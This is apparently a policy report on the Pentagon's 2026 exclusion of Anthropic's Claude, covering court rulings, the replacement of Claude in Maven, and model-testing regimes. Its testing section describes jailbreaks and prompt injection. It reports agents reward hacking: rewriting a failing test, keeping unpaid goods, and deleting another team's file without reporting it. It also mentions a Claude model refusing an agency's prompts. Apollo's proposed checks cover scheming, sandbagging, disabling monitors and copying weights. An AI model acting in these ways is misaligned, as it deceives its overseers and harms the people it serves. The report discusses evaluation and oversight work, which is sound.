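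Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the Pentagon in the other case, thought Lin had given operational risk too little weight. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he agreed that "national security" should not end judicial review, but argued that a critical supplier creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A commander planning around Claude would want to know in advance whether a task was allowed. But Lin's judgment left the Pentagon free to remove that uncertainty by changing suppliers.

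### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

At oral argument on 19 May, Judges Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They formed the majority in September, and Katsas wrote the opinion.

The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk under section 4713, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the law was about hostile states and other bad actors. The majority relied on the ordinary meanings of the words, under which to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, and to "deny" something can simply mean to decline to allow it. The question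 was therefore "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

On this reading, a supplier is a supply-chain risk if it can restrict how its product works in a way the Pentagon thinks endangers national security, even if the supplier doesn't lie, hack or wish the country harm.

Henderson read the same words and the law's history as requiring "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition a contractor becomes "not only a risk but a certainty" if it can enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse mistakenly reports her as saying that Anthropic did fit the definition, probably because its summary omits a "not".

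Both readings have some support in the text. Judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which favours Henderson's reading. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". Those choices favour the majority's reading, at least on the narrow point that the supplier need not be an enemy.

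The majority is less convincing when it defines "manipulate" as merely skilful control. Every software company controls how its product works, so the definition would cover almost any supplier and leave the Pentagon to decide which ones are a danger. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress's own words describe different threats.

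The majority also found no constitutional violation. It held that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic immediately on urgent national security grounds, as Morse (2026) explains in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. Section 4713 allows an agency to act first in an urgent case and hear the supplier afterwards. The Pentagon later reconsidered its decision, and Anthropic had the result by 4 June. The Pentagon evidently refused to reverse the exclusion, since the court later rejected a second petition along with the first.

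The urgency is hard to reconcile with Michael's email of 4 March and the six months Hegseth allowed for a transition. A department that expected sabotage within days would not keep using the product until autumn. The government's best answer is that it could not replace Claude immediately during a war, but needed to stop contractors from building it into anything new.

### The petition for a full-court rehearing

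On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or by all the D.C. Circuit's active judges. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedents and with Lin's judgment.

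Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. But Anthropic's chances are better because the panel was divided and the question affects every company selling software to the government.

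The petition was still pending in late November, and no decision was public by early December. If the court agreed to rehear the case, that would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but Anthropic would stay excluded unless the court also suspended the designation.

### How two courts could disagree

The simplest explanation is that the courts applied different laws. One covers adversaries who subvert systems, and the other covers any person who manipulates them, so a company that openly insists on contract limits can fall under only the second. Both judgments can therefore stand, and Anthropic could win every appeal in the California case and still be excluded from the Pentagon's systems under section 4713.

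Lin's case was also much broader than the D.C. Circuit's, because it included a president's order to every agency and a boycott that the government could not defend. Both made the episode look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit had to review the section 4713 designation, and a rule about what the Pentagon puts in its own systems is easier to connect to national security.

The judges also disagreed about how much to defer to the secretary. The majority in Washington thought that national security called for "more deference" and that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Lin first looked for evidence that the feared sabotage was plausible, and found none. Such evidence mattered much less under the majority's definition, because nobody disputed that Anthropic wanted to restrict Claude's use.

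Differences between the statutes do not fully explain the constitutional rulings. Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same dispute. If one was retaliation for speech, it is hard to see why the other was not, unless the refusal alone would have led him to make the narrower one. Neither court has to follow the other. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin, the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to take up the question.

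### What contractors had to do

Contractors had the hardest time in the first month. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) told clients that the designation covered all of Anthropic's products, services and affiliates. A memorandum from the Pentagon's chief information officer applied the ban to all contracts with the defence industry and gave the department 180 days to remove Claude. Hegseth's post, which nobody had withdrawn, still banned all business with the company.

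More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about working with it. One partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract, which had nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's injunction prevented most of the measures from taking full effect.

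The Justice Department then narrowed the ban in court. According to Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the department's lawyers said the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project. They said contractors could use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

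The basic position changed surprisingly little after 26 March, despite six more months of litigation and two opposite judgments:

- A contractor could not supply Claude to the Pentagon as part of a product or service, because the section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout.
- It could use Claude in commercial work and for other federal agencies, as far as those agencies allowed.
- If its programmers used Claude to write code for the Pentagon, it needed legal advice. The Justice Department's assurance concerned section 3252, and MeriTalk described the remaining ban in April as covering contractors' use of Claude "in their work with the Pentagon".

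The uncertainty about programming tools may cost companies the most. A company can check whether its product sends prompts to Claude, but it may have no record of which lines of code a programmer wrote with Claude's help a year ago. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced a "compliance crisis" over such code already built into their products. A cautious company would ban Claude entirely, which gives Hegseth's boycott some of its intended effect even though it was unlawful.

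### Can the Pentagon now exclude any supplier who refuses its terms?

Section 4713 applies only to information technology, and officials must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work. They must also tell Congress, and the D.C. Circuit can overturn a decision that has no support in the record. A company's refusal to cut its price is not a restriction on how its product works.

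But most software licences restrict use, for example by limiting the number of users, forbidding copying or ruling out uses the maker has not tested. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could treat such a limit as a security risk if it might interfere with a mission. Courts that defer heavily to the secretary will seldom find him wrong on this. CCIA, a technology trade association, fears that the law has become a way to force suppliers to accept the government's terms. Its members sell to the government, so it has an interest in the outcome, and it had joined the *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

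The Pentagon has a good case for being able to drop a supplier it doesn't trust. Soldiers may depend on the product, and if the department waits for proof of sabotage, that proof may come only during a battle. Trust also depends on judgements about people that are hard to prove in court. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from other companies' products, and whether it could publicly find the company to be a risk without hearing from it first. Anthropic never claimed a right to keep the contract.

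The Justice Department's own account suggests that the Pentagon could have used a milder option, contract instructions, instead of a designation. If it can separately tell contractors not to use Claude even as a programming tool, it can also tell them not to use Claude in their products. Instructions would have taken longer, but with a six-month transition already planned, the delay was probably acceptable. They would also have spared Anthropic a label that frightened customers with no connection to the military.

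The designation may also make suppliers less candid. Michael counted an executive's question about an operation as part of the risk, without establishing whether the question was about ethics or about Claude's ability to do the job. Another company that doubts its model can handle a military task now has a reason not to say so. On a classified network, the Pentagon may have no other early warning from the people who trained the model.

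## Replacing a model that is already in use

The Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude after President Trump announced a ban on it. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks until early 2026. American forces kept using it in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's announcement. Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven.

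### One quick job and several slow ones

Software like Maven sends text to a model and uses the reply. Once a replacement is on the network, changing which model receives the text takes minutes. "It's simple to swap out the models," a source close to Palantir told Scientific American.

The prompts take longer to adapt. A user may type one short question, but in most such software the model also receives standing instructions on which documents to use and how to set out the answer. Programmers usually work these out by trial and error with one model. Suppose a prompt asks for a list of vehicles and their coordinates, which another program then puts on a map. If the new model adds a sentence before the list, the second program may fail, and somebody will notice at once. It is harder to notice if the new model rounds the coordinates, because the map will look normal even though the vehicles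 are in the wrong place.

Connected tools cause similar problems. A programmer gives the model a list of tools, such as a document search, and the model decides when to use each one. A replacement model may search less often and answer from what it learned in training, in which case the programmer has to rewrite the instructions and check the results again.

Replacing Claude in Maven would take a good deal of rework. Two people told Reuters that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with "Claude code", probably meaning Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). Programs that Claude Code wrote don't necessarily need Claude to run, but one of the two said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as replace the model, so some of Maven evidently did depend on Claude. A week later,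 Palantir didn't seem to have a replacement ready. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that its products "are integrated with Anthropic" and would "probably" work with other language models in future (Bloomberg, *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat*, 2026).

Each rebuilt workflow then needs to be tested against the old one, and the new model needs security approval before it is used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, told Scientific American that software changes in the department can be "excruciating", and that installing Microsoft Office takes months.

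Users may take the longest to adjust to a new model. People who have worked with a model for months know which prompts it handles badly and which answers need a second look. Kahn worries that after a switch they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The heaviest users are most at risk, since they built the most elaborate workflows around how Claude behaves.

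Kahn described Claude's role on the Pentagon's classified networks as closer to a chatbot than an agent, running on top of existing software with no connection to weapons. Agents will be harder to replace than Claude was, because they work through many steps and a small difference in an early step can change all the later ones.

### The 180 days

In his post of 27 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider (Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026)). Anthropic had little to hand over, because Palantir and the Pentagon held the workflows, the data and the network. Amodei said he was discussing a "smooth transition" with the department in case they could not agree, and that he did not want soldiers to lose important tools during major combat (Fortune (2026)).

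An order of 6 March then gave the department 180 days. Counting from that date, the move went as follows:

- **Day 11 (17 March):** Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says it will take more than a month to start the transition, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
- **Day 94 (8 June):** The department is testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).
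- **Day 180 (2 September):** The deadline passes.
- **Day 188 (10 September):** Emil Michael puts the move at about 90% and expects the rest by the end of the month.
- **Late September:** Sources tell the BBC that Claude is still in Maven.
- **Early October:** The Pentagon tells the BBC that the move is complete.
- **Day 219 (11 October):** Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says on CBS that Claude has "already been replaced", with no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

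If Stanley was right, the transition could not begin before about day 42, which left at most 138 days to complete it. The Pentagon overran by about a month. That is quick for an organisation that takes months to install Microsoft Office, especially since there was a war during at least part of that time.

The delay probably did the military little harm, because the copy of Claude on its classified networks kept working. A supplier able to cut off the service at once could have left a gap of several months. Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic was and saw the risk of losing access (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

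It is unclear whether Michael's 90% measured users, systems or workflows. People usually leave the most awkward cases until last. There is no public figure for the cost either. Palantir's Maven-related contracts have a potential value of more than $1 billion, but outsiders cannot tell from that figure what the rebuilding cost or who paid for it.

Some contractors started replacing Claude faster. The managing partner of J2 Ventures, a defence technology investor, told CNBC that ten start-ups in its portfolio had backed away from using Claude for defence work and begun replacing it within days of the ban (Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). Start-ups have fewer users to retrain, and they had large defence contracts to lose.

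### When did Claude leave Maven?

Michael told reporters on 10 September that "all" of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said Claude was still there in late September, which contradicts him if both meant the same thing.

Maven's users are spread over many commands, so most could have moved off Claude by July while a few workflows still used it. Claude could also have remained installed as a fallback after its replacements took over the daily work. In either case, Michael's "all" was too strong, but he was right about most of what Maven did.

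His praise for ChatGPT and Grok in Maven is good evidence that replacements had arrived by September, though Claude may still have been running beside them. It is weak evidence about quality, because he led the break with Anthropic, was giving a second-hand account, and was comparing new versions of ChatGPT with a version of Claude that may have been months old.

The later statements don't settle the matter, because the BBC's sources, the Pentagon and Sankar could all be correct if Claude was in Maven in late September and gone by early October.

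Sankar's claim of "no operational impact" also deserves some caution. He credits customers' ability to switch models with driving Palantir's commercial growth, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. It may well be true in the sense that no operation stopped, but the Pentagon has published nothing that shows whether analysts made more mistakes in the first weeks after the switch.

The switch does not have to be permanent. Three weeks after his CBS interview, Sankar said that Palantir still works with Anthropic and that he doesn't regret it (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic*). If Anthropic wins its rehearing and the Pentagon wants Claude back, Palantir will at least have experience with the newer versions.

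### "Solely reliant on one model"

Michael now considers the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of the dispute. Vincent quotes him asking what would have happened if that model had been Gemini, or any other that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". He favors having several models because the leading model changes so often. NSPM-11 also calls for several vendors.

He was describing the classified networks, since Gemini was already on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon had signed agreements with four model makers by July 2025, seven months before the ban, but only one of them was on the classified networks, where losing a vendor would hurt. Signing more companies doesn't help until their models are installed and tested and people have built work around them.

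Sankar said that by October the department was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google in place of Claude, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so no supplier can take it back. Application developers choose the model themselves. This gives the Pentagon variety, but an application built on Grok needs its prompts checked before it will run properly on ChatGPT.

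Keeping several models ready for every workflow takes a lot of testing. A headquarters that wanted each of its 40 workflows to run on three models would have 120 combinations to test at the start, and 40 more each time a supplier released a new version. It would take less testing to keep a tested second model only for the few workflows that a commander can't do without, and to switch to it for a day now and then to see what breaks.

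Smaller companies have also gained from the ban. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals, combatant commanders and wealthy investors were suddenly calling small defence AI start-ups in April. But a start-up without a facility clearance won't soon be a backup on a classified network.

### What the vendors have in common

Of the eight companies with classified-network agreements, only SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had an established frontier model to offer in place of Claude.

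Several models can also fail together if they share a host. Amazon Web Services hosted Maven in early 2026, and an outage at the data centre Maven used would have stopped any model running there. The Pentagon could spread its models across the clouds of the companies it has signed, but it hasn't published which model runs where.

A chip shortage would take longer to cause problems. Most frontier models run on Nvidia chips, and a shortage would make it harder to add capacity for a replacement after thousands of users had lost their usual model, though it would not stop a model that is already installed. Google is less exposed because it designs its own chips.

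The eight companies also accepted the same "any lawful use" term. Michael said the whole industry had agreed to serve the department in the same way "except for one" (MeriTalk). Common terms make it easier to switch suppliers, but they also mean that a scandal over a lawful but unpopular use of AI could set off protests at several companies at once. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and employees of both OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in court in 2026.

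Mathews (2026) reported that the Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir. Maven is now a program of record, which makes it easier to adopt across the military (Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026)). The department can change models inside Maven more easily than before, but it depends more than ever on Palantir to connect them. Replacing Palantir would mean moving the data sources, maps and strike planning as well as the prompts.

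### Mythos during the ban

One part of the Pentagon was using Anthropic's newest model while another was removing Claude. In April, sources told Axios that the NSA had access to Mythos Preview, and one of them said its use was also spreading in the wider department. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026)). The Pentagon declined to comment to Axios, but Senator Warner's later account of the NSA's test of Mythos 5 makes the claim about the NSA hard to doubt.

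Michael's explanation was that Mythos belonged in "a different category". He told a Politico conference that Anthropic would not be a vendor to the department, but that the government had to use Mythos to find and patch its own weaknesses and would do the same with OpenAI's models. The distinction makes some sense, because an agency can resume an interrupted search for software flaws a week later, whereas a commander may need an answer from Maven within minutes.

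The distinction is harder to maintain if the June report that Ferreira describes is right that Mythos was intended for offensive operations and that Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Michael had called Claude "a black box controlled by a hostile party" when the company had no access to it. Engineers inside the NSA would have far better opportunities for sabotage. Either the agency had found a way to manage that risk, in which case the Pentagon might have managed it with Claude too, or it thought Mythos was worth the risk.

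Civilian agencies were in a different position, since a court had suspended the president's order against Anthropic in March. But their technology chiefs said they had no clear direction from the White House on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian government networks, received full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June but still had no clear guidance (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*).

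Days later the government disrupted the supply again by ordering Anthropic to limit foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, another of its top models. The company suspended both (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 later that month. By 1 July the Commerce Department had given permission to restore the models, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. It is not public how long the affected NSA offices went without Mythos 5.

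A second vendor would have been of limited use to them. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a competitor to Mythos, in the spring, and Michael expected Google and xAI to follow. But an office using the second-best model may miss flaws that the best one would find, and a foreign intelligence service may find them first. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that a long conflict with Anthropic could become "a massive liability" for national security. The Pentagon can easily keep three suppliers of similar quality for office work, but in hacking one company may be well ahead for months at a time, and the Pentagon would then depend on that company even if it had contracts with others.

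## Testing models before and after purchase

The Pentagon had to test models from OpenAI, Google and xAI before they could take over Claude's work, and it will have to test their successors too. A buyer needs to know whether a model does the job, whether someone could misuse or steal it, and whether it will act against instructions. Each question needs its own tests, and a model can do well on some and badly on others.

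### What the tests involve

Testers find out whether a model can do a job by giving it samples of the work. For a model that summarises intelligence reports, they might take 500 old reports, have experienced analysts list what each summary should contain, and count how often the model leaves out something important or makes something up. A model that scores well on English shipping reports may still do badly on an intercepted phone call in Farsi.

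Testers check for misuse by writing jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, and counting how many succeed. They also try prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, covers both kinds of attack. It puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with biological weapons at 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

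Even at these low rates, an attacker who keeps trying may succeed. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 2.9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.971^50, or about 77%. Real attempts are not independent, since similar prompts tend to fail together and skilled attackers learn from their failures. But the calculation shows why a buyer should ask how many attempts a score allows for.

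To find out whether a spy could steal the model's weights, testers have to examine the networks, buildings and staff of the company and its cloud host, because prompting the model can't show this.

Testers usually check whether a model follows instructions by giving an agent a task with a forbidden shortcut and seeing whether the agent takes it. A common fault is reward hacking, in which the agent passes the automatic check without doing the work as intended. For example, an agent asked to fix a program might rewrite the test that the program was failing. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that testers mostly rely on people or other AI models to spot the cheating, and that both can be unreliable. The paper proposes planting loopholes whose use a computer can detect automatically.

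Cheating also makes tests of whether a model does the job unreliable, because an agent can score well by gaming the test instead of doing the task. NIST, the US government's standards agency, links the problem to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results and can therefore reward exploiting a loophole as readily as solving the task.

A model can behave badly and still earn a genuine high score. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, the highest of the three, but kept goods it had not paid for. A model can also be careful and of no use to its buyers, as the Claude model was when it refused the disease-control agency's prompts.

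### CAISI's agreements with five companies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is AI companies' main government contact for testing. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, four days after the Pentagon announced its classified-network deals.

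CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It tests for abilities that matter to national security and for the risks they bring. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can ask questions that would themselves reveal secrets.

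Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions shows what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals, but not how the product on sale will behave. For a military buyer, the version with fewer safeguards may be the more useful one to test, because government versions such as Claude Gov have looser limits than the public ones.

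A bad test result has no automatic consequence. NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements" and gives CAISI no power to delay a release or stop an agency from buying. A company has good reasons, including its reputation and its next contract, to fix a serious flaw that the government has shown it. But if it disagreed with CAISI about how serious the flaw was, it could release the model anyway, and a Pentagon office could buy it.

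Some Pentagon suppliers are also missing from the list. Nvidia has no announced agreement with CAISI, although Palantir's Shyam Sankar named its Nemotron model among Claude's replacements. The missing agreement matters less for an open-weight model such as Nemotron than it would for ChatGPT, because CAISI can test Nemotron without Nvidia's help once Nvidia releases it.

### Thirty days of early access

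Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites companies to let the government in earlier. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is concerned mainly with hacking. It works in three steps:

1. The government develops a classified set of tests of models' cyber abilities and sets a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models exceed it, after consulting other officials, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
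2. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing is likely to be covered.
3. If it is, the company can give the government up to 30 days with the model before any other trusted partner gets it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The length of the window was a compromise. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because a general release usually comes after trusted partners have had access, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

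Taking part is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which the order cannot be read to authorise a compulsory licence or "preclearance". A law firm's commentary on Mondaq predicts that taking part may become nearly compulsory in practice, because companies that stay out risk reputational damage and closer national security scrutiny. That seems likely for companies that sell to the Pentagon, but less likely for developers with no government business.

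The order gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for testing AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a start date, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. In late August the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's key role in the programme but did not name the companies taking part, DiMolfetta reported. The document was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

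The government has good reason to keep the cyber tests secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and an enemy could learn which attacks worry the government most. These reasons don't explain why the list of companies is also secret, or why officials don't disclose what they do when a model worries them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers had already attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in the week the White House finished the framework.

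Even after a thorough review under the order, a buyer would still have much to find out. A buyer can tell little from a model's skill at hacking about whether it can summarise a report, or whether it will delete a file it was told to keep.

### Apollo's proposals for models that hide their aims

Researchers call it scheming when a model pursues goals its developers or users did not intend and conceals them. Scheming is much harder to catch than an agent editing a test, which is usually easy to catch once somebody looks. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, proposed in October 2025 that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do the same before relying on a model (Pistillo and Stix, 2025, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*).

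The Pentagon already has principles that AI should be "reliable" and "governable". A reliable model dependably does what its designers meant it to do and avoids what they did not. A governable one can be switched off when it misbehaves. Pistillo and Stix want to turn these principles into tests of specific behaviour, such as whether a model:

- tries to disable the software that monitors it or copy its own weights elsewhere;
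- deliberately does badly on a task;
- secretly gives itself access to tools it should not have;
- passes information to outsiders without telling the user;
- lies about what it has done.

They also propose control evaluations, in which testers assume the model is working against them and check whether the surrounding safeguards would still contain it. These partly address Emil Michael's fear that a hostile supplier could plant a hidden fault in a future version of Claude, because a buyer who has tested its safeguards against a hostile model doesn't have to trust any supplier as much.

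Military work may give a model more reasons to hide something than office work does. Pistillo and Stix point out that a developer may have trained its model to protect privacy and avoid helping with serious harm, while an intelligence agency wants it to gather private information or attack a network. Asking for "minimal refusal rates" deals only with open refusals, which the agency can respond to by complaining or buying another model. If the model instead quietly does the work badly, the agency may act on the result.

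Testing would start in a controlled setting and then move to realistic conditions, at first with only unclassified information and few permissions. If a model behaved suspiciously, testers would return it to the controlled setting to find out why. Before testing, agencies would write down the results they expected, so that nobody could lower the standard after seeing the scores.

The proposals have limits that Pistillo and Stix mostly acknowledge. They know of no test that can prove a model reliable, and compare theirs to a background check that looks for warning signs. They also expect future models to recognise when they are being evaluated, which would make good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Most of their evidence came from artificial situations, often ones in which researchers had given the model a conflicting goal. Apollo also has an interest in governments requiring the kind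 of test it runs. The proposals are still worth adopting for agents with access to sensitive systems, because a test that misses some problems is better than no test.

Their most practical idea is that, until new guidance is ready, the Pentagon could write these tests into the success criteria of its prototype agreements and award a production contract only to a model that meets them. Officials must already determine that a prototype has succeeded before they can skip a new competition, so the tests would be part of a decision they already make.

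### What Congress ordered for fiscal 2026

The annual defence act, which became law in December 2025, contains Congress's main instructions on testing. Section 1533 requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing the department's models. The framework must cover performance, testing procedures, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles. The amount of testing is supposed to depend on the risk of the use, so a tool for picking targets should get more testing than a tool for travel forms.

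The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two sections of the act that deal with security. Section 1512 requires a policy for all the Pentagon's AI systems on dangers such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what a model learns from. Section 1513 extends security requirements to the companies that develop or host the models. The report also covers a requirement for standards on testing AI in the intelligence agencies. The act bars the Pentagon from using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, whatever their test results, but allows waivers for research and some other work.

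Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to plan for more advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, broadly meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The committee must also study what rival countries are doing.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up the Steering Committee | 1 April 2026 |
| Set up a task force on sandboxes, isolated systems for trying out AI | 1 April 2026 |
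| Set up the model assessment team | 1 June 2026 |
| Update Congress on the security requirements for companies | 16 June 2026 |
| Steering Committee reports to Congress | 31 January 2027 |
| Finish the assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| Finish assessing major systems | 1 January 2028 |

It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon met the 2026 deadlines. As of 30 June, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign that the Steering Committee existed, three months after it was due. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee, so this is weak evidence that it missed the deadline. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months, so even if the Pentagon set it up on time, it may meet just three or four times before its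 report is due.

The assessment framework has a bigger problem with timing. Congress gave the team about 18 months to write it and another seven to apply it. If the leading model changes every month, as Michael says, it could change more than 20 times before the Pentagon has to finish a single assessment. A framework built around the models of early 2026 would be out of date by the time it was finished, but one that sets the method and allows the questions and pass marks to be updated can still be useful.

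The duty to assess also covers only "major" systems, meaning those in operational use with at least 500 users a year in the department. Maven and GenAI.mil easily qualify. A system built on Mythos that a small NSA team uses to break into foreign networks might not, though a misbehaving model could do far more damage there than it could while helping 500 people write memos. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess such systems. A better rule would consider a system's permissions as well as its number of users.

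Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the harm of slowing AI down against the benefit of better security. Hegseth had already written in his January strategy memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may be right about some uses, but his position is a poor starting point for the comparison Congress asked for because it assumes the answer before anyone has measured either risk.

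### Drafts for fiscal 2027

In July 2026, the House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 defence act included the two proposals most relevant to testing, one on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon and the other on using AI agents quickly and at scale. The two chambers were still negotiating the act, and its final text may differ a good deal. Draft provisions can be removed late, as when Congress dropped a plan to override state AI laws from the previous year's act shortly before passing it.

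Incident reporting would catch some faults that testing misses. If the reports stay inside the Pentagon, other commands can avoid repeating a mistake, but a supplier with no access to the classified network cannot train the fault out of the next version. A useful rule would require the Pentagon to send the supplier at least a sanitised description of each fault.

The two proposals also depend on each other. An office that deploys agents quickly will find faults that laboratory tests missed, but this helps only if someone records them. Without reporting, the office could repeat another office's mistake a week later.

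### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan published its tracker on 1 December 2026. Its test of reward hacking gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that testers ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

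| Company | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
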